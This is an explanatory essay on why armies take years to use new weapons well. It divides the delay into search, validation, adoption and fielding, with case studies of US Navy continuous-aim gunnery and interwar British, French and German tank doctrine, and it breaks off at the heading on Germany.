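# Why armed forces take years to use new weapons well: search, validation, adoption and fielding

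## The delay between a working weapon and its effective use, and its four stages

Armed forces have often had a working weapon for years, sometimes decades, before they used it to full effect. Historians and political scientists study this delay as part of military innovation, which covers changes in a force's methods as well as its equipment. The subject has gained practical importance with artificial intelligence (AI), because software that can propose and test new ways of fighting might shorten the delay. It would do so only by reducing the time spent on proposing and testing.

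The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's 1994 essay *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the longbow to the nuclear missile. It found that the major armed forces of each period acquired the new technology fairly quickly. Most of those that fell behind had the equipment but lacked new methods for using it and an organisation built to carry them out. France in 1940 is his clearest example.

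The American Civil War shows the same pattern within single armies. Union and Confederate commanders quickly used railways to move and supply their troops and the telegraph to coordinate them. But they took years to see that rifled muskets and artillery had made the massed attacks of Napoleon's day ineffective, and they kept ordering them at Fredericksburg, Gettysburg and Spotsylvania. A likelier reason than conservatism is that the railway helped them do what they already wanted to do, while the rifle required them to give up the massed attack. Conservatism alone cannot explain why the same generals were quick with one technology and slow with another.

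Krepinevich's premise of equal access needs a qualification, because owning a weapon means little when few people can use it. Any kingdom could make a six-foot yew bow, but England had built up its pool of archers over decades of war against the Scots and the Welsh, and France did not exploit the new infantry tactics until late in the fifteenth century.

The delay matters because technical leads are short. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship with only big guns as its main armament, in 1906, but by 1910 Germany's building programme had partly offset Britain's advantage. If a force needs twenty years to learn to use a weapon well, its rivals will also have the weapon for most of that time.

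### Dating the innovation lag

The innovation lag is the time between a weapon's technology becoming mature and a force using it to full effect. A technology is mature when the equipment works well enough in service conditions to support the later use, even if nobody has thought of that use yet. If maturity also required someone to have thought of the use, the lag would exclude the years spent looking for it.

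Muskets are a rough example of this delay, with dates mostly from Krepinevich. Muskets that could pierce plate armour at a hundred metres appeared in the 1550s, but they were slow to reload. In the 1590s the Dutch compensated by drawing up their men in long lines, so that one rank fired while the others reloaded. This required a great deal of drill but no new gun. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden then combined lines of musketeers with pikemen, cavalry and fast-firing artillery, and won at Breitenfeld in 1631. The lag from the 1550s to 1631 was about eighty years, and roughly half of it passed before anyone had worked out the line formation.

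The delay between a working weapon and its effective use has four stages: search, validation, adoption and fielding. Search leads to an operational concept, a statement of how forces will fight with given means to achieve a given result. Adoption turns that concept into doctrine, the officially taught account of how a force fights.

| Stage | What happens | The stage ends in the year when |
|---|---|---|
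| Search | Someone works out and states a new way of using the weapon | someone first sets out, on paper or by demonstration, the concept that the force later uses |
| Validation | Games, trials, exercises or combat test the idea | the results would satisfy a fair sceptic |
| Adoption | The institution commits money, posts, careers and official doctrine | all four commitments are in place |
| Fielding | Units receive equipment, organisation and training | enough units are ready for the idea to affect a campaign |

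Validation depends on what would convince a fair sceptic, so that the strength of the evidence is kept separate from the work of persuading people. If an admiral rejects a sound trial, the delay he causes counts as part of adoption, not validation. Validation can also happen in peacetime. Krepinevich points out that navies accepted the change from wood and sail to steel and turbines without a war.

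A historian can search the records for the signs that Thomas Mahnken, an American scholar of strategy, listed in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2012). The early signs are books, journal articles and speeches about new methods of combat, and groups that study recent wars. Next come experimental units, testing grounds and war games. Later, a service founds permanent units, rewrites its doctrine, opens new branches and career paths, and changes what its schools teach. Mahnken meant the list for analysts watching the Chinese armed forces from outside, so his signs show that a phase is under way but not when it finished. The table's last column therefore has to be stricter. Field exercises appear twice on his list, once to explore an idea and once to practise it, so a historian can tell which stage an exercise belongs to only from its purpose.

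The start and end of the lag are the hardest points to date. *Developing a Model of National Security Innovation* (Greenwalt, 2025) treats a system's first operational deployment as the marker of innovation, because only then can operators use and test it. That is a reasonable start date for the lag. The end is hard to date because, as Greenwalt concedes, the quality of a military innovation remains a subjective judgment until a force uses it in a conflict. Fielding is therefore usually dated from the campaign in which the new method worked, but the units may have been ready well before the war, so this date is the latest possible one.

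Innovation lag is separate from operating tempo. Tempo is how fast a force carries out tasks it already knows, such as choosing targets. Software that cuts the time between sighting a target and striking it from an hour to a minute raises the tempo, but the force may still be fighting in the old way, and its innovation lag may be no shorter.

### How the stages compare with earlier schemes

Mahnken's scheme, as set out in *Innovating for Great Power Competition* (Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker, 2023), has three distinct but often overlapping phases: speculation, experimentation and implementation. Speculation roughly corresponds to search, experimentation to validation, and implementation to adoption and most of fielding. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck divide the process into invention, incubation and implementation. Krepinevich lists four elements rather than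 phases: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. He holds that a military revolution needs all four, but doesn't say that they come in that order.

| Four stages | Mahnken | Horowitz and Pindyck | Krepinevich |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the lag) | speculation, at times | invention of the hardware | technological change, systems development |
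| Search | speculation | invention of the idea | operational innovation |
| Validation | experimentation | incubation | operational innovation |
| Adoption | implementation | incubation, then implementation | organisational adaptation |
| Fielding | implementation | implementation | organisational adaptation |

Speculation has an entry in the top row because people can speculate about equipment that does not exist. Mahnken and colleagues recount that in the 1950s the US Army imagined jeeps that could hover and fly, and awarded contracts to develop one.

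This scheme differs from the older ones mainly in splitting implementation into adoption and fielding. For adoption, the people who control budgets and promotions have to agree to the change. Fielding takes factories, training grounds and time. A service can commit itself fully to an idea and still have nobody trained to carry it out, and a remedy for a problem in one stage may not help in the other.

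Krepinevich's transition times include the years in which engineers were still inventing the equipment. He puts the naval shift from wood and sail to the dreadnought at roughly half a century, and the shift to nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, with their doctrine and organisations, at roughly fifteen years. The French navy put steam engines and screw propellers into auxiliary ships in 1846 and began building seagoing ironclads in the late 1850s, but turbines and long-range rifled guns came decades later. The innovation lag for any one of these naval technologies was therefore shorter than fifty years. The contrast between the two figures is still informative. Krepinevich explains the pace of a transition partly by how hard the great powers were competing, and the nuclear powers were competing very hard.

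### Why adoption may move at the pace of promotion

Adoption can take years even after the evidence is in. The best-known explanation comes from Stephen Peter Rosen, a political scientist at Harvard, in *Winning the Next War* (1994; first edition 1991). In his account, peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers see that the security environment has changed. They form a new theory of victory, meaning an account of how the next war will be won, and translate it into new tasks for the force. Then they create a promotion path for officers who practise those tasks.

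That last step sets the speed, because officers who know a new weapon from their own service are mostly junior when it arrives. They will control budgets, postings and doctrine only when they become admirals or generals, which takes two decades or more, so the new way of fighting gains influence about as fast as they are promoted. *Winning the Next War* therefore advises planners to think twenty to thirty years ahead.

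Rosen's example of a failed innovation is counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas, in the US Army of the early 1960s. President Kennedy pressed for it, and the Army complied on paper, but serving as an adviser to foreign troops did not help an officer's career, and the new specialism never became established. *Military Innovation* (2005), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares Rosen's theory with a rival one by Barry Posen, who thinks that major innovation needs civilian leaders to intervene because services resist it. A determined minister could take years off the adoption stage if Posen is right, but if Rosen is right, the minister can only speed up a change that officers have already begun, because he does not decide who gets promoted.

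I̶t would be a mistake to treat the length of a career as a law of nature.

Rosen drew mainly on twentieth-century American cases and set nuclear weapons aside as a special case. Krepinevich puts the nuclear transition at fifteen years, including invention, which is less time than an officer takes to rise from lieutenant to general. A service that needs to move faster can also retrain officers who already hold rank, or promote specialists early. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian armed forces argues in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the war in Ukraine has completely removed Rosen's limit on the speed of adoption. The speed of promotion is best understood as the usual pace of adoption when nothing forces it to go faster.

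### The arithmetic of a faster stage

If the stages follow one another, the total lag is their sum. Where two stages run at once, the time they share counts only once. And if the first idea fails its tests, people have to go back and search again, so that search and validation happen more than once. With S, V, A and F for the lengths of search, validation, adoption and fielding, O for the overlap and k for the number of rounds of search and testing, the total lag L is:

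L = k(S + V) + A + F − O

In a hypothetical case with one round and no overlap between stages, search lasts 3 years, validation 4, adoption 7 and fielding 6, for a total delay of 20 years.

| Invented case | Search | Validation | Adoption | Fielding | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Search ten times faster | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17.3 |
| Search and validation ten times faster | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7 | 6 | 13.7 |
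| Adoption twice as fast | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 16.5 |

In this example, halving the adoption time shortens the total delay more than making search ten times faster, which saves less than three years. Adoption is the binding stage here, meaning the stage whose shortening would bring the result forward the most.

The general rule comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the remaining parts limit the gain. If a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

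1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the invented case, search and validation take 7 of the 20 years, so p is 0.35. If they go 10 times faster (s = 10), the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.65 + 0.035), or about 1.46, and takes 13.7 years instead of 20. Even if search and validation took no time, the factor would be 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54, because adoption and fielding would still take 13 years.

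If the idea needs three rounds of search and validation, each as long as the first, those stages take 21 years and the total rises to 34. Making both ten times faster cuts the total to 15.1 years, a saving of almost 19 years, compared with 6.3 years when only one round is needed. The benefit of faster search and testing therefore depends heavily on how often the first idea turns out to be wrong. Three equal rounds is probably too pessimistic, since people learn something from a failed test.

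Overlap between stages, by contrast, reduces the time saved by speeding one up. If adoption begins halfway through the four years of validation, the total is 18 years. If validation becomes ten times faster and adoption still begins at its halfway point, the total falls to 16.2 years. Validation is 3.6 years shorter, but the force gains only 1.8 years because adoption was already running during the second half of validation.

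### Where the method is weak

The measured length of the delay depends on when the weapon is judged to have matured, and people can reasonably disagree about that date. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, gives reasons to distrust what a weapon's backers said at the time. He lists psychological causes such as the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long a task will take), the can-do culture of the US armed forces, competition between the services, and programme managers who misrepresent their projects to win resources. Performance in service is therefore a safer guide to maturity than the backers' promises. A historian who measures the delay from the first confident announcement will find a long lag and blame soldiers for years that the engineers still needed to finish the weapon.

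Technology also keeps improving during the lag. Europeans had a recipe for gunpowder by 1267, and cannon appeared on their battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later. By Krepinevich's account, artillery began to force besieged cities to surrender in large numbers only in the 1420s. Slow learning may explain part of that delay of almost a century, but the weapon had also changed. Gun-makers had lengthened the barrels, cheaper iron had cut the cost of a cannon by about a third, and a new way of preparing powder had made each shot stronger. The cannon of the 1330s could not have achieved the same results. In a case like this, it is better to give a range of dates for maturity and check whether the binding stage is the same at both ends of it.

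The stages also do not always occur in order. The US Marine Corps issued a first draft of its manual for landing operations in 1934, began a series of fleet landing exercises in 1936, and used the results to revise the manual. It issued provisional doctrine before most of the testing, so adoption began years before validation ended. The formula can account for this as overlap, but it cannot account for a change in one stage that makes another longer.

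The US Army's Pentomic Division is an example of this. In April 1954 the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, ordered work on more mobile formations that could disperse to survive nuclear attack. By October 1956 his successor, Maxwell Taylor, had outlined a division of five battle groups, each able to fight on its own. Two and a half years is very quick for such a sweeping change. But with the equipment of the day, commanders could not communicate with units scattered so widely, and the Army abandoned the design in the early 1960s. Mahnken and colleagues blame poor testing and refinement. Because the Army rushed one stage, it had to reorganise again. Strictly speaking, the innovation lag had not begun, since the technology the idea depended on was not mature.

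Failures like the Pentomic Division seldom become famous, which is a problem for anyone who reasons from famous cases. Mahnken and colleagues say that the study of military innovation favours large successes with a powerful effect on the battlefield. The abstract of *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a conference paper, describes the selection bias as severe enough to undermine the literature. Two scholars have studied these neglected cases. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that some innovations leave a force weaker. A service whose commitments grow while its resources shrink may gamble on a new capability, cut older ones to pay for it, and find that the new one cannot do the job alone. Magula, in *The Innovation Gamble*, asks why armed forces sometimes implement a major change and then spend more money undoing it.

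This bias distorts the estimates in more than one direction. Weapons that no force ever learned to use well drop out of the sample, which makes the average lag look too short. Abandoned ideas leave fewer traces than the successful one, so search appears to have taken fewer rounds and been easier than it was. But writers are drawn to notorious delays, which makes the typical lag look too long. The distortion is probably worst for adoption. In the famous cases the doubters were wrong, so every year they held out counts as a loss, but the record contains little about the years in which other doubters kept a bad idea out of the force.

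## Continuous-aim gunnery in the US Navy, 1898–1905

In continuous-aim gunnery, the gunner keeps his sight on the target throughout the ship's roll. Percy Scott, a British captain, developed the method in 1898. The US Navy adopted it between 1902 and 1905, after its technical bureaus had first ignored it and then declared it impossible. The case is useful because the method needed hardly any new equipment, so engineering and manufacturing explain little of the delay.

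The standard account is *A Case Study of Innovation* (1950) by the American historian Elting Morison, who later reprinted it as "Gunfire at Sea".

### From waiting for the roll to following it

Before 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed the gun, estimated the range and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the matching angle. He left the barrel fixed, looked along open sights like those of a rifle, and waited for the ship's roll to carry them onto the target. Morison points out that the roll limited how often the gun could fire. He also notes that the pointer needed a moment between deciding to fire and pressing the button, so he had to decide while his sights were still off the target. If the ship rolls at half a degree a second and the pointer misjudges that moment by a fifth of a second, the shot passes about eight feet too high or too low at 1,600 yards.

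Scott commanded the cruiser HMS Scylla in the Mediterranean. His memoir, *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy* (1919), describes a gunnery practice in a heavy swell at which only one man put his shots near the target. That man worked his elevating wheel fast enough to hold his sight steady while the ship rolled, and Scott set out to teach the others to do the same.

According to Morison, Percy Scott made three changes. He altered the gear ratio of the elevating wheel so that the barrel moved up and down quickly. He remounted the telescopic sight so that the recoil no longer drove the eyepiece into the pointer's eye. He also built a practice device that sailors called the "Dotter". A small target moved up and down in front of the muzzle at about the speed of a ship's roll, and each time the pointer pressed the trigger, a pencil marked his aiming error on a card. Crews could use it in a flat calm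 without firing a shot.

None of this required a new weapon. Ships had carried rifled guns for about forty years and telescopic sights for at least eight, and Scott made his changes on board. On his next ship, HMS Terrible, he replaced the telescopes' cross-wires with hairs from a midshipman's head.

In May 1899 the Scylla's six 4.7-inch guns fired 70 rounds and made 56 hits, or 80 per cent. The Terrible, with a crew that Scott had found ignorant of gunnery, made nearly 77 per cent in 1900. Many officers did not believe these results, so in 1901 he took 17 independent umpires to sea and made 102 hits with 128 rounds. The best evidence came from another ship, HMS Barfleur, whose captain copied Scott's training. Her hit rate rose from 42 per cent the year before (47 hits with 111 rounds) to 72 per cent after a month's training (114 hits with 159 rounds). Scott is a partisan witness who spends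 much of his memoir attacking the Admiralty, but the Barfleur's result did not depend on his leadership. By the end of 1901 there was little reason to doubt that his training worked.

### Sims's reports and the trial on dry land

William Sims, a lieutenant in the battleship USS Kentucky, met Scott on the China Station, the naval command in East Asian waters. Morison dates the meeting to 1900, while Scott dates it to early 1901. With Scott's help, Sims altered the guns on his own ship, and after a few months' training their crews were shooting remarkably well. He sent 13 long reports to Washington, giving the British scores and his own and describing the equipment and the drill. He also explained that the elevating wheels on American guns were often too stiff and slow to follow a ship's roll, and that the few telescopic sights had cross-wires so thick that they hid the target.

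The Bureau of Navigation and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns and sights, filed Sims's reports without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately shocking and sent copies to other officers in the fleet. This prompted the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance to reply that American equipment was about as good as British, so the trouble must lie with the men, whom their ships' officers were responsible for training. He added that continuous aim was impossible, because in the Bureau's experiments five men working the elevating gear of a 6-inch gun could not compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

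The Bureau had run these experiments at the Washington Navy Yard, on solid ground. Morison identifies the mistake as forgetting Newton's first law, by which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. On land the barrel starts at rest, and the men have to swing it up, stop it and swing it down again. At sea the deck tilts, and the barrel only has to go on pointing where it already points. Its inertia helps to hold it there while the pointer turns the wheel to let the deck move around it. For a barrel balanced on its pivots, with moment of inertia I (its resistance to being turned) and a roll whose angular acceleration is a, the turning force needed is roughly:

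On land: I × a + friction

At sea: friction

Inertia alone can hardly explain why the five men failed. Five degrees in ten seconds is a slow roll, and moving a five-ton, five-metre barrel at that rate requires a torque (I × a) of a few hundred newton-metres at most. One man could supply that by pushing on a lever a metre long. The more probable cause was the friction and gearing of the standard mount. The gearing was meant for setting a range slowly, and Sims had reported that it needed altering. If the mount was the cause, the Bureau had tested its old gear and presented the result as a fact about the new method.

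Scott had also run a trial on dry land. When his men blamed the new telescope for wild shooting with a small practice gun, he mounted the gun on a rigid platform on an uninhabited island off Crete and fired it repeatedly at one elevation. The shots still scattered widely, so the fault lay in the gun. Scott was right to remove the ship's motion because he was testing only whether the gun shot straight, whereas the Bureau removed it when testing a method designed to deal with that motion.

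The Bureau could also have checked its claim more simply, because crews on Scott's ship and on some American ones were using continuous aim while its chief was writing that it was impossible.

A trial can fail because the idea is wrong or because the trial itself is flawed, and someone needs a reason to check for flaws. The men who ran this trial belonged to the Bureau, whose designs Sims was attacking, and they also chose the place, the gear and the standard of success. A negative result supported their designs, so they had no reason to repeat the experiment. A test run by the body under criticism can therefore fail as validation even if everyone reports the measurements truthfully, as may have happened here. A trial at sea under a captain with no stake in either side would have been far more convincing, and the Barfleur's experience suggests that it would have taken about a month.

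Morison also attributes the resistance to Sims being a junior officer 8,000 miles away and to the navy having just beaten Spain with the old gunnery. He gives most weight to the navy being a society whose routines and ranks rested on its existing weapons, so that its members sensed that a new way of shooting would upset those too. He also thinks Sims's belligerence made it hard for self-respecting men to give way. Sims may therefore have caused some of the delay himself, although his politer reports had achieved nothing.

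### Roosevelt and the spread through the fleet

Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt in November 1901, according to the Naval War College Archives' guide to the *William S. Sims papers*. Roosevelt's brother-in-law William Cowles, a naval officer, returned the papers with a letter to Roosevelt on 17 December 1901 that called Sims an alarmist but wanted him encouraged. Ten days later, in a letter to Sims (1901), Roosevelt thanked Sims for his suggestions but told him he was too pessimistic. The same day, in a letter to Admiral H. C. Taylor (1901), Roosevelt asked for ideas on improving the navy's gun pointing. Sims came home only late in 1902, when he became Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years.

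Roosevelt's backing was probably necessary, but the reform also needed a senior ally inside the department. A year passed between Sims's appeal and his appointment. Scott's memoir includes a letter from an American officer who credits the chief of the Bureau of Navigation with wanting one man to be responsible for the fleet's shooting and choosing Sims. Sims had no formal authority as inspector, but the chief acted on his advice. This evidence supports a weaker claim than Morison's conclusion that no armed force can reform itself without outside help.

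Sims centralised the training of gun pointers and turned target practice into a competition that ranked ships by how fast they scored hits. American crews had previously scored themselves by their shells' splashes, while the British counted holes in a canvas target. The first practice under the new system convinced the authorities that much of the gun gear was faulty, as Sims had been telling them from China. After 1903 the gunnery officer became one of the most powerful men on a ship, and promotions soon reflected this. In Rosen's theory, this change in promotions determines how fast an innovation takes hold.

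In April 1905 Roosevelt wrote to Sims that he was pleased with the improvement. In July 1906 Sims wrote to Roosevelt that American marksmanship had surpassed that of the British. Sims was by then judging his own work, but Scott agreed that the Americans had quickly gone ahead.

The Royal Navy, Scott's own service, had the idea first but was slower than the US Navy to use it. Scott submitted drawings of the Dotter in June 1899. The Admiralty tried to improve the design, and the official version he saw in December 1902 needed expensive alterations. In 1901 a committee under Scott drew up new rules for the annual firing. A junior lieutenant at the gunnery school rejected them, and the Admiralty adopted them only in 1905. By October 1904 Scott was recommending a paper by Sims to British officers in *Gunnery Lecture No. III*.

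### How much the shooting improved

Morison's best-known figures come from two practices at 1,600 yards. In 1899 five ships of the North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at the hulk of a lightship and made two hits between them, both on the sails. Six years later one gunner made 15 hits in one minute on a target 75 feet by 25, and half of them struck a bull's-eye 50 inches square.

The contrast is real, but it exaggerates the average gain because it compares the combined score of five ships with that of a single gunner, who fired at a different target. He was probably also using a light gun, since the best shot in the Terrible fired only eight or nine rounds a minute. Morison also says that accuracy in the two navies increased by 3,000 per cent, but admits that the figure does not mean much. Scott's averages are a better guide. In 1900 British ships with the same guns as the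 Terrible hit with 28 per cent of their rounds, and in 1907 the fleet's average was 79 per cent. That is nearly three times as many hits per round, before counting any gain in the rate of fire.

Results in battle are harder to compare. Morison counts 121 hits from 9,500 American shots in the war with Spain, or 1.3 per cent. *American Gunnery*, a newspaper summary of a magazine article, says 98 per cent of shots missed at Santiago, at an average range of 2,800 yards, but only 90 per cent at Manila, where the ranges were longer. Practice at 1,600 yards was also much easier than the fighting that navies expected. Scott concedes that the threat of torpedoes would have forced ships to fight from much farther away, where they needed instruments and observers aloft to correct their fire. The new way of aiming had therefore taken full effect by 1905, but long-range gunnery would take longer to develop.

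### When was the telescopic sight mature?

Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, later claimed that accurate naval gunnery began with him, aboard USS Yorktown on 12 September 1892. He had applied for a patent on a telescopic sight in March 1891. At its first trial, early in 1892, the shots fell about 400 yards short, and the captain reported that the sight was of no value. Fiske said he had merely failed to line it up properly with the barrel. The Bureau of Ordnance, under an earlier chief, gave him ten more rounds. That September he fired five of them with the same sight, and all five went close to the target. The Bureau could evidently be open-minded about a device when the proposal did not attack the Bureau's own work. However, Fiske also had an interest in the result, and he aimed the five shots himself.

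The innovation lag to 1905 is 13 years if the sight was mature in 1892, or seven if it became mature only when Scott remounted it in 1898. The later date is safer. In 1894 a board of officers found Fiske's sight clearly better than open sights, but the shock of each shot upset its setting. Most of the larger guns of the early 1890s also lacked mounts that let the barrel slide back beneath a fixed telescope.

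The binding stage also depends on the date chosen for maturity. Morison credits Fiske with a vague sketch of continuous aim in 1892, but in Fiske's own description of his invention the gunner fires when the roll brings the sight onto the target, which is the old method with a better sight. Nobody had yet worked out the new method. If maturity is dated to 1892, search therefore lasted six years and was the longest stage. If it is dated to 1898, search took almost no time and adoption was the binding stage. Validation also lasted about three years, but finishing it sooner would have helped the US Navy little, because Sims began to press for the method only after he had met Scott.

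A perfect source of ideas could have proposed continuous aim in 1892 and saved up to six years of search. The navy would probably have lost some of that time anyway, since Fiske's sight spent about a year in its box aboard the Yorktown before anyone tried it. After 1898 such a source would have changed almost nothing, because Washington received the idea in writing 13 times, with scores and instructions. A clear explanation of what was wrong with the dry-land trial might have helped, but only if it had reached someone who could overrule the Bureau.

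| Stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1892 or 1898 | 1898 | None | Only if the sight was mature in 1892 |
| Validation | 1898 | 1901 | Adoption | No |
| Adoption | 1901 | About 1904 | Validation, fielding | Yes, if the sight matured in 1898 |
| Fielding | 1903 | 1905 | Adoption | No |

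## Tanks in Britain, France and Germany, 1918–1940

In May and June 1940 the German army defeated France in six weeks, although the French had more tanks and many of them were better. Britain had invented the tank, France had built more of them than any other country during the First World War, and the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own any. All three armies had seen tanks in action by 1918 and then had two decades to work out how to use them. Comparing them is close to a natural experiment, because the weapon was roughly the same and the armies differed.

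### How equal the armies were

Historians' counts vary with the vehicles they include, but most give Germany about 2,500 tanks at the start of the 1940 campaign and France more than 3,000. Brett Steele's *Military Reengineering Between the World Wars* (2005), a study for RAND, an American research institute, rates the French cavalry's S-35 as the best overall tank of 1940. The heavy B-1 bis had a 75 mm gun that could knock out any German tank of the late 1930s, but France had only 365 heavy tanks of this family, according to Corum's *A Clash of Military Cultures* (1994). Corum's figures also show that France was weaker in some other equipment.

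| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks with radios | Heavy tanks only | All |
| Armoured cars | About 350 | More than 600 |
| Anti-aircraft guns (1939) | About 4,000 | More than 13,000 |
| Aircraft | More than 2,200, plus about 400 British | About 3,600 |

The difference in radios does little to weaken the comparison between the French and German armies, because it came from their different ideas about tanks. The French had the technology, since a commercial ultra-high-frequency link between Britain and France opened in 1931. But between 1923 and 1939 their armed forces spent only 0.15 per cent of their budget on communications equipment, and they gave priority to the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. French commanders did not expect to manoeuvre with tanks, whereas German planners did and assigned signals specialists to tank design.

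French weakness in the air is harder to dismiss as a cause of the defeat. French air doctrine had changed three times in a decade under successive ministers, and Corum estimates that no more than 40 per cent of the bombers were fit to fly in May 1940. Little of this resulted from the army's view of tanks, so the speed of the defeat probably makes the French army's use of armour look worse than it was.

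A reasonable range for when the tank matured is 1931 to 1937. By the end of the First World War, the British Tank Corps had eight tanks in operation, and the medium tanks of the late 1920s broke down even on short trips. By about 1931, radio allowed one commander to control a moving tank force, but the British army received its first tank suited to long-range operations only in 1937. This range gives Germany an innovation lag of three to nine years. The lag was much shorter than the musket's eighty years, partly because theorists began arguing about tanks long before the equipment was ready.

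### Britain: early trials and a doubtful conclusion

The British army started early with tanks, but *From Matildas to MBTs*, from Aberystwyth University, follows the familiar account that the German success of 1940 exposed how far British armoured forces had fallen behind. The army's leading theorists were Colonel J. F. C. Fuller and Captain Basil Liddell Hart. In an essay published in 1920, Fuller argued that a remodelled, mechanised division would be worth four or more existing ones in a great war. Liddell Hart wrote in 1924 that the tank would take over the work of the infantryman and the field gunner. Both thought that tying tanks to infantry would waste the tanks' speed.

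The idea appealed to an army with too much to do and too little money, because Fuller and Liddell Hart were offering more fighting power from fewer men at lower cost. The British Empire was at its largest, but in August 1919 the cabinet had told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The army's budget fell by a quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26.

In 1927 the British army assembled the Experimental Mechanised Force, the first fully mechanised combat brigade in the world. In that season's main exercise, it raced an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry to a piece of high ground and lost, because the infantry marched overnight. In 1928 the same infantry division, now with some tanks, armoured cars and extra artillery, fought the force to a stalemate.

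These results gave little support to the idea of tanks fighting alone, but they didn't refute it, because the force had a poor mixture of vehicles and Major General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercises, had deliberately planned those of 1928 to bring out its limits. The defenders used flags to represent anti-tank guns, and Liddell Hart objected, with some reason, that no real division could afford so many guns. He concluded that the remedy was a force made up almost entirely of tanks. Kuo reads the trials as a warning that the army ignored, while RAND reads them as proof of the tank's decisive superiority over infantry and cavalry. Since historians can still read the trials in opposite ways, the results could hardly have satisfied a fair sceptic at the time.

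The army broke up the force after the 1928 season and did not form a permanent tank brigade until 1933. It wrote doctrine without waiting for better evidence. Its manuals of 1929 and 1931 described brigades of light and medium tanks that would win decisive victories without the other arms.

The 1934 trial did the most damage. Colonel George Lindsay wanted to place the tank brigade inside a mechanised division of all arms, while the brigade's commander, Percy Hobart, wanted it to operate almost alone. They agreed to test a mixed force under Lindsay, which had three days to break through and destroy the enemy's supply and command centres. The opposing infantry division sent motorised troops behind Lindsay's force, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won. The tank officers blamed Lindsay's leadership, but after this single exercise his mixed division, probably the better idea,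 lost support to Hobart's independent brigade. Kuo adds that the difference between the two designs is easy to exaggerate, since neither included much infantry or artillery of its own.

Britain's tank forces remained short of money and attention. According to RAND, Britain entered the war with two armoured divisions available for France, one of them too poorly trained to be useful. The final pre-war design for an armoured division had only one infantry battalion, compared with the standard of four later in the war.

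### France: the methodical battle and the one-year soldier

French officers drew a different lesson from the First World War. More than 100,000 French soldiers had died in frontal attacks in the war's first month, whereas carefully prepared attacks behind massed artillery had succeeded in 1918. The army's regulations of 1921 therefore set out the "methodical battle". Infantry would advance about five kilometres under heavy shelling, then halt while the guns moved up, and attack again on a later day. Higher headquarters controlled the timetable, and junior commanders had little freedom to change it. Tanks moved at the infantry's pace and helped it advance.

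French staff officers supported this doctrine with calculations. A 1937 study cited by Corum concluded that a single 25 mm anti-tank gun would destroy 19 of 30 attacking tanks. It assumed an effective range of 1,000 metres, 15 rounds a minute and a hit with every fourth round. If every hit destroyed a tank and no tank hit the gun, destroying 19 would take 76 rounds, or about five minutes. The tanks would be in range that long only if they advanced no faster than about 12 kilometres an hour, so the study assumed the slow attack that French doctrine already prescribed. At 25 kilometres an hour, the gun would destroy about nine.

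In trials, tank crews could see little of the battlefield, and infantry could find ways to stop them. Tests in 1933 appeared to prove that tanks could operate only with strong infantry and artillery support. That finding was largely correct, and the British would relearn it with heavy losses in North Africa. But it did not settle whether tanks should slow down to match the other arms or the other arms should speed up. The French slowed the tanks. They had led the world in half-tracks, lorries with tracks at the rear that could carry infantry across country, but they virtually stopped developing them in 1933. A German firm had licensed the French system in 1927, and by 1940 German armoured and motorised divisions had many kinds of half-track.

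The training of conscripts gave the French a practical reason for caution. France cut compulsory service to one year in 1928 and restored two years only in 1935. If men serve for T months, arrive at a steady rate and need t months to learn their job, the share of trained men in the ranks at any time is:

(T − t) / T

If the job takes six months to learn, half the men are trained at any time under one-year service and three-quarters under two-year service. If it takes nine months, the shares fall to a quarter and five-eighths. A method that relies on junior leaders making quick decisions takes longer to learn than one in which units follow a timetable. RAND attributes some of the rigidity of French doctrine to the need to keep a short-service army ready for battle. A limit on fielding can therefore restrict which ideas an army is willing to adopt.

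But short service cannot be the whole explanation. Germany returned to conscription in 1935 and had about a hundred divisions by September 1939, so most of its soldiers were not long-service professionals either. Its armoured divisions made up less than a tenth of its forces in 1940, according to *Two Lectures* (Murray 2002), so only a small part of the army had to master the most demanding methods. France could have done the same. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, proposed a separate elite mechanised army. General Maxime Weygand rejected the idea because he did not want two armies, and many French politicians associated professional mechanised forces with fascism.

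General Jean-Baptiste Estienne, the founder of the French tank arm, had long argued for an independent tank force, but the army placed him under the chief of infantry. Maurice Gamelin, who commanded the army from the mid-1930s, used manoeuvres to train conscripts rather than to test doctrine. In 1936 he ordered officers to submit all books and articles to the high command before publication. The cavalry was less bound by official doctrine and created mechanised divisions around the S-35 tank. In May 1940 those divisions were covering the army's advance into Belgium when the Germans broke through farther south, at Sedan.

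After the fall of Poland in September 1939, the French command hurriedly authorised two divisions of heavy tanks. Eight months was too little time to turn crews trained for infantry support into formations that could manoeuvre on their own.

### Germany: a method before the tanks

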